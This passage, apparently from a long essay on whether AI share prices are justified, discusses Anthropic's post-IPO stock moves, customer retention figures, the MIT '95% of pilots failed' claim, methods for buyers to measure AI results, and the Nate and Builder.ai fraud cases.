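(The first-day close comes from Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, and the price at the weekend from InTickers' *Anthropic, PBC (ANT) Stock Analysis*. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price*, gives the opening price and the prices for 24 November.)

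Anthropic's shares lost about a sixth of their value in the three trading days from the release of a proof of one of the most famous results in the history of mathematics, although Lean experts had declared their confidence in the proof before the second of those days. The fall counts against the idea that impressive demonstrations hold up share prices. *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions two other influences, a scandal surrounding Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and worry about the debt behind data centres. The scandal cannot explain everything, because *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) reports that on 23 November Huang's return sent AI infrastructure shares sharply higher while Anthropic's slid.

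Then the shares recovered. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) connects the rebound with a debate about growth, spending and proposals to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports the December record, set as investors considered AI's new results in cryptography. It would be arbitrary to choose either the November fall or the December rise to support a story about demonstrations.

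The shares rose by about half between the close on 24 November and the December record, though the company published no new accounts in that time. Speculation or deep uncertainty about future profits could produce swings of that size, and the small supply of shares may have contributed. The offering price and valuation imply about 18 billion shares, including those that Anthropic may still have to issue, and the company's sale put only about 6% of them on the market. With so few for sale, a small group of optimists or pessimists can move the price a lot.

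### What customers learn by paying

Customers know better than shareholders whether AI works for them, and their spending is on record. Rijo reports that by the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million.

Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning the customers it had a year earlier, including those who had since left, were now paying about nine times as much in total.

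That is exceptional growth, but it doesn't show how many customers renewed. If ten customers paid $100,000 each last year, and this year nine leave and the tenth pays $9 million, retention is still 900%. Anthropic has enough large customers that such an extreme case is very unlikely. Still, investors would learn more from the share of customers who stay for a second and third year, and few of Anthropic's large accounts are old enough to measure that.

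Many businesses pay for AI by the amount of text a model reads and writes. Payment per use gives quicker evidence of customer satisfaction than a yearly licence, because a disappointed customer can stop paying immediately. But customers also pay for failed attempts, so an AI company can earn more from an agent that needs five tries at a task than from one that succeeds the first time.

Customers seem to notice quality and price. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to several Claude models that people disliked and a strong rival from OpenAI, though some observers blame a seasonal dip. Nolan reports that lower prices and contract discounts cost the company about $600 million in revenue between those two quarters. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that some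 organisations had cut back because of usage costs, and Tech Brew's *Anthropic's opening bid* describes companies that had hit spending limits and were considering cheaper models. Hospitals that bought Watson for Oncology had no similar way to compare suppliers month by month.

Returning customers are imperfect evidence of good results. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimates that the advantage from a benchmark lead halves in six to twelve months, whereas the cost of switching suppliers lasts. A company may keep paying for Claude because it has built Claude into its software and removing it would take a lot of work. Some AI customers are start-ups that pay with investors' money, so their spending depends on the same optimism that supports AI share prices and would fall if that optimism faded.

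Some revenue is less secure for other reasons. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's sales, and 5–7% of the year's revenue came from customers the company later found to be breaking its rules (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*).

### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

The most quoted figure on customers' returns, that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI, is also one of the weakest. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and newspapers reported it in August 2025. The group reviewed more than 300 publicly announced projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences.

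Many headlines reported this as a 95% failure rate for pilot projects, which is inconsistent with the group's own numbers. Those numbers are split between general chatbots and task-specific tools.

| Share of organisations that | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Used them successfully | 40% | 5% |

The widely quoted 95% covers every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell of the table, including those that never tried a task-specific tool. Among organisations that ran a pilot, one in four succeeded with task-specific tools and four in five with general chatbots.

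The definition of success was also strict and rather subjective. Users or managers had to describe a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. The group looked for returns about six months after a pilot, so a tool that needed a year to pay for itself could easily count as a failure. The evidence came from managers who attend AI conferences and from announced projects, neither of which is a random sample. The group was also developing technology for connecting AI agents, and it recommended agents that remember and learn as the way to get better results.

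The report provided a small test of the four-link claim, because it appeared to be a published measurement with an unfavourable result. On 19 August Nvidia fell 3.5% and the software company Palantir fell about 9%. The report was only one possible cause, since OpenAI's Sam Altman had just said that investors were overexcited. Nvidia was back above its earlier price within six weeks. Either investors recognised the flaws in the report, or their valuations had never depended on customers getting quick returns.

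### Better measurements, and how a buyer can make one

*Firm Data on AI* (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their companies used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The answers are executives' estimates, and most of the three years came before the AI agents of 2026. Even so, the answers suggest that AI had not yet transformed the average business.

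Studies of single tasks give more encouraging results. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant gradually, comparing those who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by 15% on average, and new workers gained the most.

The employer did not have to understand how the assistant chose its words. Other buyers can copy the method. They can send some jobs to the new system and others to the old one at random, keep the graders from knowing which is which, and count the cost of each good result, including the time that staff spend on checking. To detect a difference *d* between two success rates near *p*, each group needs roughly this many jobs:

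n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

If an old process succeeds 80% of the time and a new one 85%, a company needs to compare about 900 jobs under each process to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. A large call centre handles that many in a day, but a company that uses AI to choose which competitor to buy will never have 900 results to compare.

Buyers can count the wrong thing even when they have plenty of jobs to count. The software company Intercom has charged $0.99 each time its AI support agent, Fin, resolves a question. The customer pays nothing for an acknowledged failure, which is close to the warranty a sceptical buyer would want. But Intercom also counts a question as resolved if the person leaves without asking for more help, and some of those people will have given up.

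Counting results does not work when the buyer cannot recognise a bad one. In 2025 the Australian government published a report on its welfare system that it had commissioned from the consultancy Deloitte for A$440,000. A researcher at the University of Sydney noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte had used an OpenAI model for part of the work, and it refunded some of the fee. The government had accepted the report without noticing the false citations, which a librarian could have found in an hour.

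### Nate

A buyer who checks only results cannot tell who produced them, which matters far more to an investor than to a shopper.

Nate, a New York start-up founded in 2018, made an app that let people buy from almost any online shop with a single tap. It raised more than $40 million and told investors that AI filled in the order forms and needed people only for rare difficult cases. American prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with fraud in April 2025. They allege that he claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines were typing in the orders.

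Shoppers had no reason to complain if the right shoes arrived, so their satisfaction showed only that Nate could deliver orders. Nate's value to investors depended on delivering them cheaply. Suppose each order brings in $1. If software completes an order for 2 cents, a million orders a month yield $980,000 before other costs. If a person does it for $1.50, the same orders lose $500,000, and the loss grows with each new customer.

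Investors could have checked the automation rate without knowing any computer science. They could have asked to see how the system had handled fifty randomly chosen orders, or compared payments to the call centre with the number of sales. Prosecutors say that Saniger hid the true rate even from most of his staff, so he might have refused, but a refusal would also have been informative.

The belief lasted about a year after Nate's largest funding round, in mid-2021. In June 2022 The Information reported that people had handled 60% to 100% of orders during 2021. Nate ran out of money in January 2023, and its investors lost almost everything.

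### Builder.ai

Investors believed in Builder.ai for much longer, even after a public warning. The London company, founded in 2016 as Engineer.ai, said customers could order an app almost as easily as a pizza, with AI assembling most of it from standard parts. In August 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had exaggerated its AI and that engineers in India did most of the work. A former executive had already sued, alleging that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, told investors the technology was nearly finished when work had barely begun.

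Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested anyway in 2023. The company raised more than $450 million in all, and its valuation passed $1 billion.

A customer could open the finished app and see whether it worked. Investors could have asked how many engineering hours each app took and whether that number was falling, because a company whose AI did most of the work should have needed fewer each year.

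Builder.ai collapsed over its sales figures, almost six years after the newspaper report. In 2025 its new management cut the estimate of 2024 sales from $220 million to about $55 million. A lender, Viola Credit, then seized most of the company's cash, and in May Builder.ai announced that it would enter insolvency proceedings.

After the collapse, a story spread online that 700 Indian engineers had been pretending to be a chatbot. Former employees told the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer that this was wrong. The company built AI tools and also employed many programmers who openly wrote code for customers.

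Both companies fit the first part of the four-link claim, since investors paid for an ability that nobody independent had measured. But Builder.ai's investors could have checked and had been told to. They either didn't check or believed the sales figures instead. False claims by a few private companies also cannot show that AI shares in general are overpriced. They do show that sales and satisfied customers, which investors usually rely on when they cannot judge the technology, are useful evidence only if the sales figures are true and investors know what it costs to serve the customers.

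### Inflated claims and weak finances

Zitron thinks the whole AI boom depends on exaggerated promises and on customers who may be unable to pay. His best evidence concerns Microsoft, which spent about $115 billion on equipment and buildings in its financial year to June 2026. It had about $34 billion in AI revenue that year, of which $24.1 billion came from OpenAI. If OpenAI ran out of money, Microsoft would lose more than two-thirds of that revenue.

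Jeffrey Funk, a technology consultant and former professor, argues in *Unicorns, Hype, and Bubbles* (2024) that investors have learned to accept stories about a distant future, most recently about AI, in place of profits. He contrasts successful technology companies of earlier generations, which became profitable fairly early, with many recent start-ups, which have lost far more money for far longer.

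Anthropic's accounts weaken this position but don't refute it. The company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times what it was a year earlier, and it came close to breaking even on operations, unlike the loss-making companies Funk describes. Zitron also denies that AI revenue growth is accelerating. He is right about Anthropic's third quarter even in dollars, since revenue rose by $5.4 billion after rising by $6.8 billion in the second. But growth of $5.4 billion in three months is hard to explain if the product doesn't work.

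### Real demand that may not repay the spending

Customers can want a product badly and still pay too little to cover what it cost to build. Goldman's figure for 2026 gives an idea of the sum required. To recover an outlay over *n* years with a yearly return *r*, its owner must earn this much each year after running costs:

yearly earnings = outlay × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Earning back $765 billion with a 10% return would take about $200 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years, or $125 billion if it lasts ten. Spending in 2027 will require further earnings. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, before costs, was running at about $68 billion a year. This comparison does not prove a shortfall, because it leaves out OpenAI, the other laboratories, and the money that Google and Meta make by using AI to sell advertising, but it does show how much the builders are relying on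 growth.

Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some parts. As of May 2026, they thought the largest public infrastructure companies were well supported by high margins and real sales. They were more worried about speculative data centres, private laboratories with very high valuations, and small companies that resell other firms' models at thin profits. Competition could hurt several of these at once, because price cuts that benefit customers also leave less money to pay for data centres.

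Anthropic's third-quarter loss came largely from having too little long-term capacity and renting more at high prices. This counts against the idea that companies had already built too much, because they would not normally have to rent at high prices in a glut. The shortage in 2026 could still be followed by a glut in 2029, when more of the planned data centres will be open.

### Prices that reflect reasonable uncertainty

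A price of $1.5 trillion could also be a fair average of very different possible values. Suppose Anthropic has a 15% chance of being worth $8 trillion, a 35% chance of being worth $800 billion, and a 50% chance of being worth $40 billion. Leaving discounting aside, the average is $1.5 trillion. Shareholders who bought at that price would have an 85% chance of losing money, including a 50% chance of losing 97% of their investment.

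The best evidence for this position is that well-informed people have forecast AI badly, sometimes expecting too little and sometimes too much. An investor in 2025 would have been wrong to rule out Anthropic's 2026 revenue or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and also wrong to rely on the deadlines that driverless-car companies set themselves.

Goldfarb and Kirsch object that a clever analyst can justify any price in this way. Their objection applies here too, so defenders of the position would need to say in advance which odds they consider reasonable. The fund manager Peter Anderson told Reuters that the shares had probably come to market overpriced, like most new listings, and that investors were now discovering their true value (*Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, 2026). If so, investors made an ordinary mistake about one share, which can happen without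 a bubble and even when people can judge AI.

### Observations that would tell them apart

The positions predict different things, although the second and third can both be partly true.

| Observation | Inflated claims | Real demand, too little profit | Reasonable uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewals after two or three years | Low once buyers measure results | High | High for some suppliers, low for others |
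| Profit on each unit of computing | Low because customers won't pay | Falls as rivals cut prices | Could go either way |
| Share prices after trustworthy tests | Mostly fall | Hardly move | Rise about as often as they fall |
| Data centres around 2030 | Many stand idle | Busy, but earn too little to cover their cost | Could go either way |
| Average return on all AI investments over ten years | Poor | Poor for builders, good for customers | Ordinary, thanks to a few huge gains |

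The third row is the most directly relevant to demonstrations, and researchers could check it with event studies of dozens of good and bad test results. The last row is the most decisive but takes the longest to check. Data on renewals and profit margins will come sooner, if companies publish it. Anthropic has not announced a date for its first full-year results as a public company, but InTickers expects them in February 2027.
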